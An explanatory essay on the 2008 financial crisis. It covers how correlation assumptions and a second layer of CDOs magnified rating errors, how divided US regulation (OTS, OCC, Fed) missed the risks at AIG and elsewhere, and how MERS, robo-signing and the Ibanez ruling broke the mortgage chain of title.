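In June 2006 S&P's software used a three-year default probability of 0.488 percent for BBB mortgage bonds. By July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted, compared with 0.1 percent of the AAA bonds. With S&P's probability, the formula puts the chance that more than half of a large pool defaults at about one in a million if the correlation is 0.3 and one in 500 if it is 0.8. The low correlation assumption therefore explains much of the surprise. One in 500 is still unlikely, so the assumed default rate was probably too low as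 well.

Reusing the grades also meant that the people who filled CDOs could pick the weakest bonds with a given grade, since the CDO teams took the grade as given. In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) studied the assets of 528 CDOs and found that downgrades were at least twice as severe for mortgage and similar bonds inside CDOs as for those outside with the same initial rating. The bonds inside CDOs tended to pay more interest, but they did considerably worse even after allowing for this and other visible differences, so buyers would have had trouble spotting them.

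Before CDOs displaced them, the investors who bought BBB mortgage tranches used to check the loans themselves. They often asked for data on every loan, took up to a week to study it and could insist that the bank change the pool. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime tranches, and their managers often had less than a day to analyze them. One manager told MacKenzie that his firm had built tools to do much of the work in an hour or two, but managers still had to buy tranches to fill their CDOs. MacKenzie thinks the loss of the old buyers probably helped lenders to lower their standards, though he calls this a plausible hypothesis because cheap credit and rising house prices had other causes too.

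### How small errors grow in the second layer

Even careful analysts could not have known the inputs exactly, and Coval and colleagues simulated the effect of small errors in them. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each, gave every bond a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and assumed investors would recover half of a defaulted bond's value. In each pool, a junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche the rest. They then put the 40 middle tranches, which were barely investment grade, into a second-layer CDO and divided it at the same points. Its middle and senior tranches both qualified for AAA ratings.

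The table shows what the ratings would have been if the true chance of default had been higher than 5 percent. It leaves out the pluses and minuses attached to ratings.

| True chance of default | First-layer senior tranche | Second-layer middle tranche | Second-layer senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as assumed) | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 10% | A | below the rating scale | AAA |
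| 12.5% | BBB | below the rating scale | B |

An error of two and a half percentage points in the default probability would lower the underlying bonds' rating only slightly, but it takes the second-layer middle tranche from AAA to the edge of junk. At a default probability of 10 percent, that tranche's expected payment falls by half, compared with 8 percent for the first-layer middle tranches and 0.01 percent for the first-layer senior tranche. The second layer also magnifies errors in correlation. When Coval and colleagues raised the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60, the second-layer middle tranche lost a quarter of its expected payment.

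Coval and colleagues kept the correlation between different pools at zero throughout their simulation. Mortgage pools of the same age, made from similar loans, would not have been independent, so the simulation probably understates how fragile mortgage CDOs were. Coval and colleagues add that large-scale subprime lending was recent, so there was little history for estimating the inputs.

### Analysts who handled both layers

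MacKenzie found two cases in which one team analyzed both layers together. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency did a drilldown on mortgage CDOs out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages and found that a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between loans reproduced the usual ratings of mortgage tranches. They then distributed the simulated losses randomly among the deals and counted how often pairs of BBB tranches failed together, which gave a correlation of about 0.8 between the tranches.

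The jump from about 0.35 to 0.8 follows from the formula. In a large pool, the luck of individual borrowers cancels out, and losses depend only on the shared state of the economy. Two large pools therefore suffer similar losses, and thin slices at the same height in each tend to fail together. These analysts found the danger using the oldest model in the same family as Li's version of the Gaussian copula, which Wired called "the formula that killed Wall Street" in February 2009. The error came from an input of about 0.3 and a procedure that treated a slice of a mortgage pool like a company.

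Modelers at the banks had criticized the formula before the crisis. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes interviews with five of them from before mid-2007. Four were critical, and one denied that the formula deserved to be called a model. They complained that they had to use a different correlation for each tranche of the same company CDO to match market prices. Banks kept the formula partly because traders, accountants and risk controllers all used it, so a trader who used a different one could have trouble getting trades approved or profits recognized. These complaints would not have drawn anyone's attention to the 0.3 correlation that agencies used for mortgage bonds.

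The specialists who found the 0.8 figure were not responsible for mortgage CDOs at the time and knew that their method was crude. They never wrote up the finding, so it rests on what participants later told MacKenzie. Some support comes from Goldman Sachs, which began to model mortgage CDOs in a broadly similar way at around the same time and seems to have got much more pessimistic results than the agencies.

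The second case is the CDO-squared, a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs, here CDOs of company debt. The CDO team rated both layers. It merged the companies from all the underlying CDOs into one pool and ran its model on that pool, so it counted diversification only once. It also noticed when several of the CDOs held debt of the same company. This method left less profit for the banks, and the CDO-squared market never came close to the size of the mortgage CDO market.

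Banks paid the agencies to rate both CDO-squareds and mortgage CDOs, and the same CDO teams did the work. If fees alone had decided the method, the agencies would have had a reason to avoid the drilldown in both cases. But the drilldown was harder for a mortgage CDO, which led back to hundreds of thousands of loans, than for a CDO-squared, which led back to companies, many of which the agency had already rated. MacKenzie's interviewees still considered a full analysis of the loans impractical, mainly because of the computing involved. Managers could also swap a CDO's assets, and each swap would have meant starting again. This difficulty explains why no one rated the loans one by one, but not why no one made a rough check, since the curious specialists had arrived at 0.8 without the loan files.

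Banks were divided similarly. Between September 2006 and January 2007, a trading group at Morgan Stanley that expected BBB mortgage bonds to fail held $2 billion of protection on them. To cover the fees, it sold protection on at least $16 billion of super-senior tranches of CDOs that consisted largely of the same kind of BBB bonds. The combined position would pay off if some of the bonds failed and most survived. According to MacKenzie, the bank's specialists in corporate CDOs would have recognized this as an enormous bet on low correlation, which their own section would not have allowed.

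### Why Griffin's figure is 0.01

Griffin writes that the agencies treated the mortgage tranches inside CDOs as almost uncorrelated, with an average default correlation of about 0.01. MacKenzie's much higher figure of 0.3 measures something different.

MacKenzie's 0.3 is an asset correlation, the ρ in the formula above. The name comes from models of companies, in which the score stands for the market value of the company's assets. Default correlation measures how often the defaults themselves coincide:

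- default correlation = (p₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where p₂ is the chance that both bonds default

In the two-bond example, the default correlation is 0 if the bonds default together 1 percent of the time and 1 if they default together 10 percent of the time. Between those extremes, it is lower than the asset correlation, and the gap widens as defaults become rarer. An asset correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a default correlation of about 0.10 for bonds with a 5 percent chance of default, and about 0.03 for bonds with a 0.5 percent chance, which is close to S&P's assumption for BBB mortgage bonds.

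The rest of the gap comes from the type of asset. Griffin takes his figure from *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017), which reports an average correlation of 0.01 for collateralized loan obligations, which are CDOs of company loans. Such a low average is expected because most pairs of loans in these pools come from different industries, and S&P's first model set the correlation between industries at zero. The figure is therefore weak evidence about mortgage CDOs.

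Even so, the agencies assumed too little default correlation. Nickerson and Griffin estimate it at 0.12 for company loans, twelve times the agencies' figure. The shortfall for mortgage bonds was proportionally about as large. With a 0.5 percent chance of default, the drilldown's asset correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a default correlation of about 0.33, compared with 0.03 for the agencies' asset correlation of 0.3.

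### Habit or fees

MacKenzie concluded that S&P probably did not choose its 0.3 correlation between subprime bonds to please the banks that arranged CDOs, although those banks paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. When S&P made the choice in 2001, subprime bonds were typically only 30 to 40 percent of a mortgage CDO's pool. The correlation between different types of loan mattered at least as much, and there S&P used 0.1, which was stricter than the zero it used between industries. A published estimate for 1995 to 2002 put the correlation of losses between pairs of American mortgage pools at only 0.06. By that measure 0.3 was cautious, although the data came from years without a national fall in house prices. Critics at the time objected to the zero between industries, not to the 0.3.

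MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger and ignored it for fees. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) also put more weight on the models, which they say failed to allow for defaults that spread across the whole economy. Two or three agencies had rated more than 80 percent of the tranches they studied, which left issuers less room to shop for a lenient agency. But they describe their evidence on the models as anecdotal, and several agencies can be lenient at once if they fear losing the same clients.

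MacKenzie's argument is stronger for 2001 than for the years that followed. By 2004 subprime bonds commonly made up three quarters or more of a mortgage CDO's pool, so the correlation between two subprime bonds had become the most important assumption. An innocent choice in 2001 does not explain why the agencies kept a similar correlation after the pools had changed.

Later legal settlements provide some evidence on this point. Griffin cites facts, agreed to by S&P, showing that it did not release a stricter CDO model on schedule because it worried about missing "potential business opportunities". The Justice Department says the agreed facts in the Moody's case cover the agency's choice of correlation assumptions for CDOs, among other matters. Moody's acknowledged those facts in its agreement to pay nearly $864 million, a copy of which the New Hampshire Secretary of State holds. Griffin and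 his consulting firm worked for the federal government and some of the states on both cases, so he is not neutral, but the companies accepted the facts he quotes.

According to Griffin, Moody's had worried that mortgage bonds inside CDOs were correlated, and it had developed and tested a new method to deal with this. One analyst there wrote, "As the correlations increase our Aaa will be even harder to achieve." That analyst understood how much the AAA ratings depended on the correlation assumption, so the division between the teams at Moody's had not hidden the problem.

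## What each regulator could and could not see

Regulators could demand records that investors would never get, so they had a better chance than anyone in the market of combining the information held by separate firms. But American law divided oversight among agencies by type of institution, so a loan that changed hands several times in a few months also passed from one agency's jurisdiction to another's.

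### The map in 2005

In the Citigroup deal, state agencies licensed New Century and the brokers who found its borrowers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised Citibank, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the Citigroup company that sold the bonds, and the Federal Reserve supervised their parent. Fannie Mae, which bought the A1 tranche, had its own regulator.

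| Regulator | Link it examined | What reached it | What it did not routinely see |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licensing agencies | Brokers and independent lenders | License files, complaints, some examinations | The bonds made from the loans |
| Federal Trade Commission | Most non-bank lenders | Complaints and its own investigations | Loan files, since it sent no regular examiners |
| OCC | National banks and their subsidiaries | Examinations and quarterly reports | Sister companies under the same parent |
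| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Examinations and quarterly reports | Most of the business of a bank's owner |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies and state banks that were members | Group accounts and other agencies' examinations | Lending by the holding companies' non-bank units |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Thrifts (savings banks) and their owners | Examinations, plus reports from other regulators | The detail of owners' insurance and foreign businesses |
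| SEC | Securities firms, bond offerings and, from 2004, the five big investment banks | Prospectuses and the firms' risk reports | Individual loans |
| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their books, including private bonds they bought | Borrowers behind the private bonds |
| State insurance supervisors | Insurers, including AIG's and the bond insurers | Accounts and lists of investments | AIG's swap unit |

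No agency regulated credit default swaps themselves.

The Federal Reserve came closest to seeing a whole banking group. But the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, securities firms and insurers share a parent, required the Fed to rely "to the fullest extent possible" on other agencies' examinations of the group's parts, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010). The Fed also had its own formal policy, adopted in January 1998, of not routinely examining holding companies' non-bank units for compliance with consumer law and not investigating complaints about them. It announced the end of that policy in September 2009.

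Banks had placed most of their subprime lending in affiliates and subsidiaries, which examiners saw less of than the banks themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* describes these units as a "regulatory no-man's-land". Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor until 2005, estimated in 2007 that independent mortgage companies, which no federal agency routinely examined, made about half of all subprime loans. Bank affiliates and subsidiaries made much of the rest.

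One data set covered lenders under different regulators. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report their loans every year, and in 2002 the Fed extended the requirement to more independent lenders and added prices for expensive loans. The reports could show where subprime lending was growing but not how risky the loans were, because they left out credit scores and whether borrowers later paid.

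### A rule that would have covered every lender

The Federal Reserve could restrict New Century's lending practices without examining the company. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 required the Fed to prohibit practices that it found unfair or deceptive in connection with mortgage loans, whoever made them. The Fed could write rules for the whole market, though other agencies would have enforced many of them.

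HOEPA also banned certain terms, such as most prepayment penalties, on a narrow class of very high-cost refinancing loans. A loan qualified if its interest rate was more than 10 percentage points above the rate on comparable US government debt, or if its fees passed a set limit. In 2001 the Fed lowered the rate threshold for first mortgages to 8 points and began counting some insurance premiums as fees. Its economists expected the lower threshold to raise the share of subprime first mortgages covered by HOEPA from 9 to 26 percent, and the inclusion of insurance premiums to raise it further, to 38 percent. An academic forecast in National Mortgage News' *Gramlich explains Fed HOEPA move* was as high as 42 percent, but it came with a warning that no one knew how lenders would react.

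The Act ended up covering about 1 percent of subprime loans. The Commission's staff thought lenders had probably changed their terms to stay under the limits. A rate threshold is easy to avoid because a lender can charge slightly less and leave the rest of the loan unchanged.

The Fed's broader power to ban unfair practices had no such threshold, but the Fed barely used it until July 2008, fifteen months after New Century went bankrupt. The Fed then required lenders on nearly all subprime loans to consider whether borrowers could repay and to verify their income. Such a rule in 2004 would have stopped the "stated" loans that Gorton described.

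The Fed had reasons for holding back. In 2001 it said it wanted to curb abuse "without unduly interfering with the flow of credit", and Congress had worried that flat bans were an imprecise tool. Even Gramlich (2007), in *Booms and busts*, thought subprime lending was promising despite its problems, because it had opened credit to low-income and minority borrowers. But he and Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, disagreed over whether to act on what they knew. Gramlich said that around 2000 he had urged Greenspan to send examiners into the lending units of bank holding companies, and that Greenspan had opposed it.

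### How federal agencies displaced state laws

Campaigners in North Carolina found that the practices causing people to lose their homes were legal. Rather than wait for federal action, they sought a state law, which the Center for Responsible Lending describes as a "second-best solution" compared with a federal one. North Carolina passed its law in 1999, and Georgia and other states followed.

Federal agencies used pre-emption, the constitutional principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, to exempt the lenders they supervised from state lending laws. The OTS claimed broad pre-emption for federal thrifts in 1996. In January 2004 the OCC issued a rule that freed national banks from state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" their mortgage lending. The OCC claimed the same freedom for the banks' operating subsidiaries, which were often state-chartered companies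 that the states had been licensing and inspecting.

Michigan objected when Wachovia, a national bank, took over a mortgage company and stopped registering it with the state. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled for the bank, so Michigan lost its right to inspect the lender's books. Two years later, in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*, the Court allowed states to sue national banks under state laws that still applied to them, but not to inspect them.

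The OCC argued that a national lender should not face fifty sets of rules, and that abusive lending was concentrated among companies it did not supervise. The second point is partly right. Pre-emption did not protect independent lenders such as New Century, and these lenders together made about half of the subprime loans. The states kept their powers over independent lenders, but many made little use of those powers. But pre-emption did remove a second inspector from lenders owned by national banks. It also weakened state legislatures' position, since a strict law now put local lenders at a disadvantage against national banks.

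### AIG and the savings bank regulator

In 1999 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) allowed AIG, an insurance group, to open a savings bank. Owning the bank made AIG a thrift holding company, with the OTS as its federal supervisor. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, compared with $1 trillion for the whole group at the end of 2007. An agency that mostly supervised home lenders was now responsible for a conglomerate operating in 130 countries. Its responsibilities included AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold credit default swaps.

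Michael Finn, a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), told a congressional panel that the law gave his agency powers over holding companies mainly to protect their thrift subsidiaries (*Statement of Michael E. Finn*, 2010). He said that regulators in more than 100 countries supervised parts of AIG, and that about 85 percent of its capital was in businesses that other agencies regulated. From 2006 the OTS brought many of these regulators together once a year.

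The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* rejects this defense. European rules required a foreign conglomerate to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the OTS had lobbied for that role, promising "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries". The agency's former director, John Reich, told the Commission that he had not understood what the role involved. He said that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how much AIG owed on its swaps.

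His examiners had known more. They reviewed the unit between April and July 2007, and the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Targeted Review* (2007) records what they found:

- The unit's super-senior swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year.
- By AIG's own estimate, $25.2 billion of this was exposure to subprime mortgages through CDOs, about a third of it in CDOs backed by securities rated BBB or lower.
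- AIG's main risk system put the risk of the swaps at zero, because it treated a loss as "statistically infinitesimal".
- A separate model set the point at which AIG would start to pay so that, in simulations with bad historical data, losses would stay below it 99.85 percent of the time.

AIG's examiners rated the risk "low due to portfolio diversification", the same reasoning that had produced the AAA ratings. They noted that subprime securities might not perform in line with their ratings, but put off a closer look until 2008. About a week after the review, Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral.

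The review also excluded treasury matters, meaning how the unit would raise cash. This mattered because AIG's contracts required it to hand over collateral if the insured bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of money long before any CDO defaulted. C.K. Lee, who headed the OTS team, told ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* that his staff knew of these provisions but "missed the impact". In March 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the OTS had one insurance specialist for several large insurers. The team eventually objected in March 2008, writing that AIG's oversight of the swap unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity", according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008).

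AIG had a second large exposure to American housing. Its insurance companies lent out securities they owned and invested much of the borrowers' cash collateral in AAA mortgage bonds, in a program that reached $90 billion. Finn says the insurers' regulators had approved the agreements behind it. State insurance supervisors therefore watched one exposure to mortgages and the OTS watched the other, though a fall in house prices would drain cash from both. This is the best example of a danger that no regulator could see from its own piece alone. Even so, the OTS supervised the whole group and could have asked about both.

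### Choosing a regulator

American banks could choose their federal supervisor by choosing their charter, or operating license. The OCC supervised banks with national charters, the Fed or the FDIC supervised those with state charters, and the OTS supervised those with thrift charters. Bart Dzivi, a former Senate banking lawyer, told ProPublica that after the 1999 Act there was a "stampede" for thrift charters among firms that wanted the OTS to supervise their whole group. The five large investment banks could choose group supervision by the Fed, by the OTS or under the SEC's new voluntary program, and all five chose the SEC's program.

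Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched regulators in 2007, from the OCC and the Fed to the OTS, after the OCC began examining its property appraisals more closely and the Fed criticized loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due. The OTS, like the OCC, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, so its income depended on attracting and keeping lenders.

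OTS examiners saw bad lending at Washington Mutual for years before the thrift became the largest bank failure in American history. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that they identified over 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency did not use its powers to force a change. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets and paid more than a tenth of the OTS's fees.

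Cases like these cannot show how much the choice of regulator matters in general, because weak banks may seek out lenient regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the grades that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, the two kinds of examiner have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months on a set schedule. Each examination ends in a grade from 1 (sound) to 5, based on capital, loan quality, management and other factors.

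| Change in grade | Share from federal examiners | Share from state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was federal examiners' turn to inspect them. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state officials were seeking jobs at the banks.

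The two sets of examiners could inspect the same bank's books under the same rules, so the gap came from judgment and resources rather than missing information. However, the banks averaged only about $100 million to $160 million in assets in 1996, and only those with good grades took part in the rotation. The result therefore provides little direct evidence about a lender as large as Countrywide, and none about lenders that no one examined.

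### Would one regulator have done better?

Britain's experience suggests that divided supervision alone did not cause the failures. A single regulator, the Financial Services Authority, supervised the country's banks, insurers and securities firms, and had publicly raised concerns about credit derivatives for several years. Yet in September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on selling securitized loans and on short-term borrowing. A year later the government had to rescue two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. In its review of Northern Rock, the regulator concluded that it had supervised the bank too lightly and with too few staff, and in 2013 Britain split the agency in two.

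Britain, which had a single bank regulator, is an imperfect test, because that regulator could not inspect American lenders and so also saw only part of the chain. But it could see Northern Rock's dependence on short-term funding in the bank's published accounts.

American regulators had warnings too. In 1999 the federal banking agencies told banks that subprime programs had already caused losses and that investors "can quickly lose their appetite for risk". In 2001 they told banks with large subprime programs to hold one and a half to three times the usual capital against the loans. This guidance did not apply to New Century, which was not a bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, as quoted by HousingWire, concluded that the warning signs "were ignored or discounted".

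Defenders of the fragmentation view can answer that divided oversight made regulators less willing to act as well as less able to see risks. A strict agency risked losing its banks to a lenient one, and each could assume that another was responsible for the loans it did not examine. Countrywide's move supports this argument, as does AIG's reliance on what the Commission called a weak regulator (Insurance Journal, 2011). But the argument concerns regulators' incentives, not whether anyone could see the danger. It is also a poor explanation for the Fed's caution over lending rules, since no lender could escape a rule that applied to everyone.

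### What the United States built afterward

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS but left most of the other agencies in place. It required eleven of them to write 243 sets of rules, by a count in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* (Awrey and Judge, 2020). Awrey and Judge argue that policymakers will always have only a fraction of the relevant information, partly because financial activity moves away from whatever the rules cover. Dodd-Frank also created three bodies meant to combine what the separate agencies could see.

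The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the heads of the federal regulators under the Treasury secretary. It can place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision, a power that would have filled the gap at AIG. The council placed AIG under Fed supervision in 2013 and released it in 2017. By the end of 2018, none of the four companies it had chosen was still under the Fed. In December 2025, the council's chair, Scott Bessent, said it would give more weight to economic growth and to reducing the burden of regulation.

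**The Office of Financial Research**, part of the Treasury, collects data for the Council and can compel firms to supply it. The office lost about a third of its staff under the first Trump administration. In December 2024 it began collecting daily reports on privately negotiated repo loans, a market on which regulators previously had little data.

**The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau** took over mortgage rulemaking from the Fed. It can also examine mortgage lenders that are not banks, so it could now send examiners to a lender like New Century. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum funding the bureau could draw from the Fed, and the bureau's acting director ordered most of its work to stop and tried to dismiss most of the staff. The courts were still considering the dismissals at the start of 2026.

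The legal entity identifier is a smaller and more durable reform. When Lehman Brothers failed, regulators struggled to add up what its many companies owed other firms, because each database named those companies differently. Governments therefore agreed on a 20-character code for every company that takes part in financial markets, and more than two million entities now have one. Together with records of who owns whom, the codes would help a regulator connect AIG's swap unit to the mortgage bonds its insurers had bought. But they carry no information about loans, so a regulator who had them in 2006 would still have needed a drilldown to learn that the bonds behind AIG's swaps were likely to fail together.

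## How the records of who owned the loans were lost

No single firm had put together the models and data needed to judge whether thousands of home loans would fail together. Knowing who owned a given loan was far simpler, and each seller could have said who did on the day of the sale. Yet by 2010 judges were asking banks to prove that they owned the loans they were foreclosing on, and some banks could not. Lawyers call the unbroken record of transfers that proves ownership the chain of title.

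### Two papers and a 90-day limit

An American home buyer who borrows signs two documents. The promissory note is a promise to repay, and the mortgage gives the lender the right to sell the house if the borrower stops paying. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor the Treasury's bank rescue, explained in its *November Oversight Report* (2010) that nobody can enforce the mortgage without the note, and that the note alone is an unsecured debt, like a credit card balance.

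A lender can sign a note over to a buyer much like a check. The mortgage needs a written assignment, which the buyer traditionally filed at the county land office. An unrecorded mortgage still binds the borrower, but its holder can lose first claim on the house to a later lender who records its own mortgage.

Securitization multiplied these steps. The 4,500 loans in the Citigroup deal changed hands three times on their way into the trust. With two documents to sign per loan each time, that could mean 27,000 signings. Some securitization contracts appear to have required every owner's signature on the note, in order. The signatures were meant to protect against an originator's bankruptcy, when its creditors might claim any loan that the papers did not show it had really sold. New Century went bankrupt about six months after the Citigroup deal closed.

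The contracts also set deadlines. A mortgage trust of this kind avoids paying tax itself only if it takes in almost no new assets more than 90 days after its creation. For a trust created on September 28, 2006, as Citigroup's was, the deadline fell in late December. The contracts generally barred loans already in default as well. A bank that discovered a missing signature in 2010 therefore had trouble fixing it, because the deadline had passed and the borrower had often stopped paying. Most of the trusts followed New York law, under which a transaction that breaks the trust's own rules is void. Critics argued that under these rules, a loan that had not reached the trust on time and with the right signatures had never reached it at all.

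The trustee was responsible for holding the mortgage documents, but according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, trustees were usually paid 0.01 percent of the pool or less a year. For a pool the size of Citigroup's, that is at most about $95,000 a year, or $21 a loan, which is too little to pay someone to read the files.

### A private registry in place of the county office

The mortgage industry found county recording slow and expensive, so it created Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS, which began work in 1995. The system works like this:

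1. The borrower signs a mortgage that names MERS as mortgagee on the lender's behalf, and the county records it under MERS's name.
2. The lender sells the loan to another MERS member. The note changes hands, but no one files anything with the county, where MERS is still the mortgagee.
3. The members log the change in MERS's database. Later sales between members repeat the last two steps.
4. If the borrower defaults, MERS forecloses in its own name or assigns the mortgage to the company that will.

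Registering a loan with Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS) cost $6.95, while filing one assignment with a county cost about $30. By November 2010, MERS members had registered 66 million mortgages, of which 33 million were still outstanding. The law professor Christopher Peterson estimated that MERS was involved in 60 percent of new American home loans.

MERS members entered the ownership data themselves. MERS had only a few dozen employees, and it let some 20,000 people who worked for its members sign documents as its officers. A servicer's clerk could therefore assign a mortgage from MERS to the clerk's own employer. The law professor Alan White later compared MERS entries with court filings in a few hundred foreclosures and found that the owner matched only about a fifth of the time. Some mismatches were harmless, since a servicer may foreclose in its own name for an owner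 it represents. But borrowers could not rely on MERS to find out who owned their loans, and county records no longer showed this.

Courts disagreed about whether MERS could foreclose. Florida appeal judges allowed it to bring foreclosures, but a Vermont judge refused because different parties had held the note and the mortgage. Standard & Poor's reported that most people in the market expected to avoid the problem simply by moving the mortgage out of MERS and into the loan owner's name before foreclosing. MERS made this a rule in 2011.

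### Robo-signing

In 22 states a lender must go to court to foreclose. The servicer files an affidavit, a sworn statement of the debt, and the person who signs it must know the facts personally.

Before the wave of defaults, servicers had mostly collected payments and answered borrowers' questions, and they admitted that the defaults overwhelmed them. Many passed foreclosures to contractors known as foreclosure mills, which earned more the faster they worked. Homeowners' lawyers then questioned the people who signed the documents, and on June 7, 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed 400 a day, or one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour day. He had signed some affidavits without reading them and without a notary present, and he said this followed company policy. A Florida court had admonished GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006.

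The testimony spread online in September, and the press called the practice robo-signing. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states. Bank of America stopped foreclosure sales in all fifty states on October 8. Ten days later, it said it had reviewed its decisions, found them sound, and would restart 102,000 cases. Wells Fargo said it would submit new affidavits in 55,000 cases. The attorneys general of all fifty states opened a joint investigation.

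### The Ibanez ruling

A Massachusetts case showed how a chain of title could break. Rose Mortgage made a loan to Antonio Ibanez. In *U.S. Bank Nat. Ass'n v. Ibanez* (2011), the state's highest court listed the loan's later owners: Option One, Lehman Brothers Bank, its parent Lehman Brothers Holdings, a Lehman company that assembled pools of loans, and finally U.S. Bank as trustee for the bondholders. Option One was the last owner in the county records. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, no one had assigned the mortgage in any of the four later transactions. U.S. Bank foreclosed in 2007, bought the house at its own auction, and obtained an assignment from Option One more than a year later.

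Massachusetts's highest court ruled in January 2011 that U.S. Bank had failed to show that it held the mortgage when it foreclosed, so the sale was void. Wells Fargo lost a companion case for the same reason. One justice wrote of the "utter carelessness" with which the banks had documented their titles.

Like the banks, Massachusetts property lawyers had grown careless. Their written standard accepted an assignment signed after the foreclosure, as Clarke (2011) describes in *Massachusetts foreclosure practice after decision in the case of U.S. BNA*. The U.S. BNA ruling overturned this practice.

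Lawyers writing on Mondaq argued that the decision left the usual method of moving loans into trusts intact and that the fault lay in the foreclosures themselves. The ruling gives this some support, since the court said a signed agreement that clearly listed the loan would have been enough, even if no one had recorded it. According to the law firm Katten, Massachusetts is also one of a few states that require a separate assignment of the mortgage, while in most states the mortgage automatically follows the note.

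### Sloppy paperwork or empty trusts

The industry argued that a few employees had skipped steps on loans that really were in default, and that better affidavits would fix the problem. Its representatives said that many lawyers had approved the procedures and that the trusts could almost always prove ownership, a claim that the finance blog Naked Capitalism attacked in *Mortgage Industry Defense is Flimsy, Congressional Oversight Panel Provides Counter-Evidence* (2010).

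Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Congress in November 2010 that the affidavits might be a sign of a worse problem. If the transfers had failed, he argued, mortgage-backed securities might have no mortgages behind them, and investors could demand their money back from the banks that had sold the bonds. At worst, he thought, the financial system could return to the conditions of autumn 2008. The law professor Katherine Porter doubted that banks could clear themselves so quickly (*Testimony of Katherine Porter*, 2010). Bank of America had reported problems in only 10 to 25 of the first several hundred loans it reviewed, but she gave the figure no weight because of years of findings against servicers.

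The Congressional Oversight Panel set out both views in a report that its five members adopted unanimously, and took no position on whether the legal arguments would succeed. It called the Treasury's assurance that the system was in no danger "premature". It also noted a separate threat from a group of investors who were trying to make Bank of America buy back loans from pools worth up to $47 billion, arguing that the bank had misdescribed the loans' quality.

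### Which fears came true

Federal examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 large servicers and published their findings in April 2011. The main findings supported the industry, since the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the servicers generally had the notes and mortgages they needed. The examiners also found affidavits signed without knowledge of the facts, and some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead because the borrower was in bankruptcy, had military protection or qualified for a trial modification. They did not check full payment histories, so they could not tell how often a servicer's own mistakes or fees had pushed a borrower into default.

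The agencies ordered all 14 servicers to change their practices and MERS to improve its controls. They also made the servicers hire consultants to find borrowers who had been harmed. In January 2013 regulators ended that search for most servicers and replaced it with cash payments, before the consultants had determined how many foreclosures were wrongful.

In February 2012, the five largest servicers, Ally (the owner of GMAC), Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 received just under $1,500 each. The servicers also promised that anyone who signed an affidavit would review the facts first.

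The fear that people who bought foreclosed homes might not own them came true in a few places. The Ibanez ruling had not settled these buyers' rights, as two justices stressed in an opinion summarized in Goodwin Procter's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Holds That Foreclosing Entities Must Hold Mortgages* (2011). Later that year, the same court held in *Bevilacqua v. Rodriguez* that a man who had bought a house from U.S. Bank after an invalid foreclosure had no title he could defend. In 2015, Massachusetts passed a law limiting how long former owners could challenge such sales.

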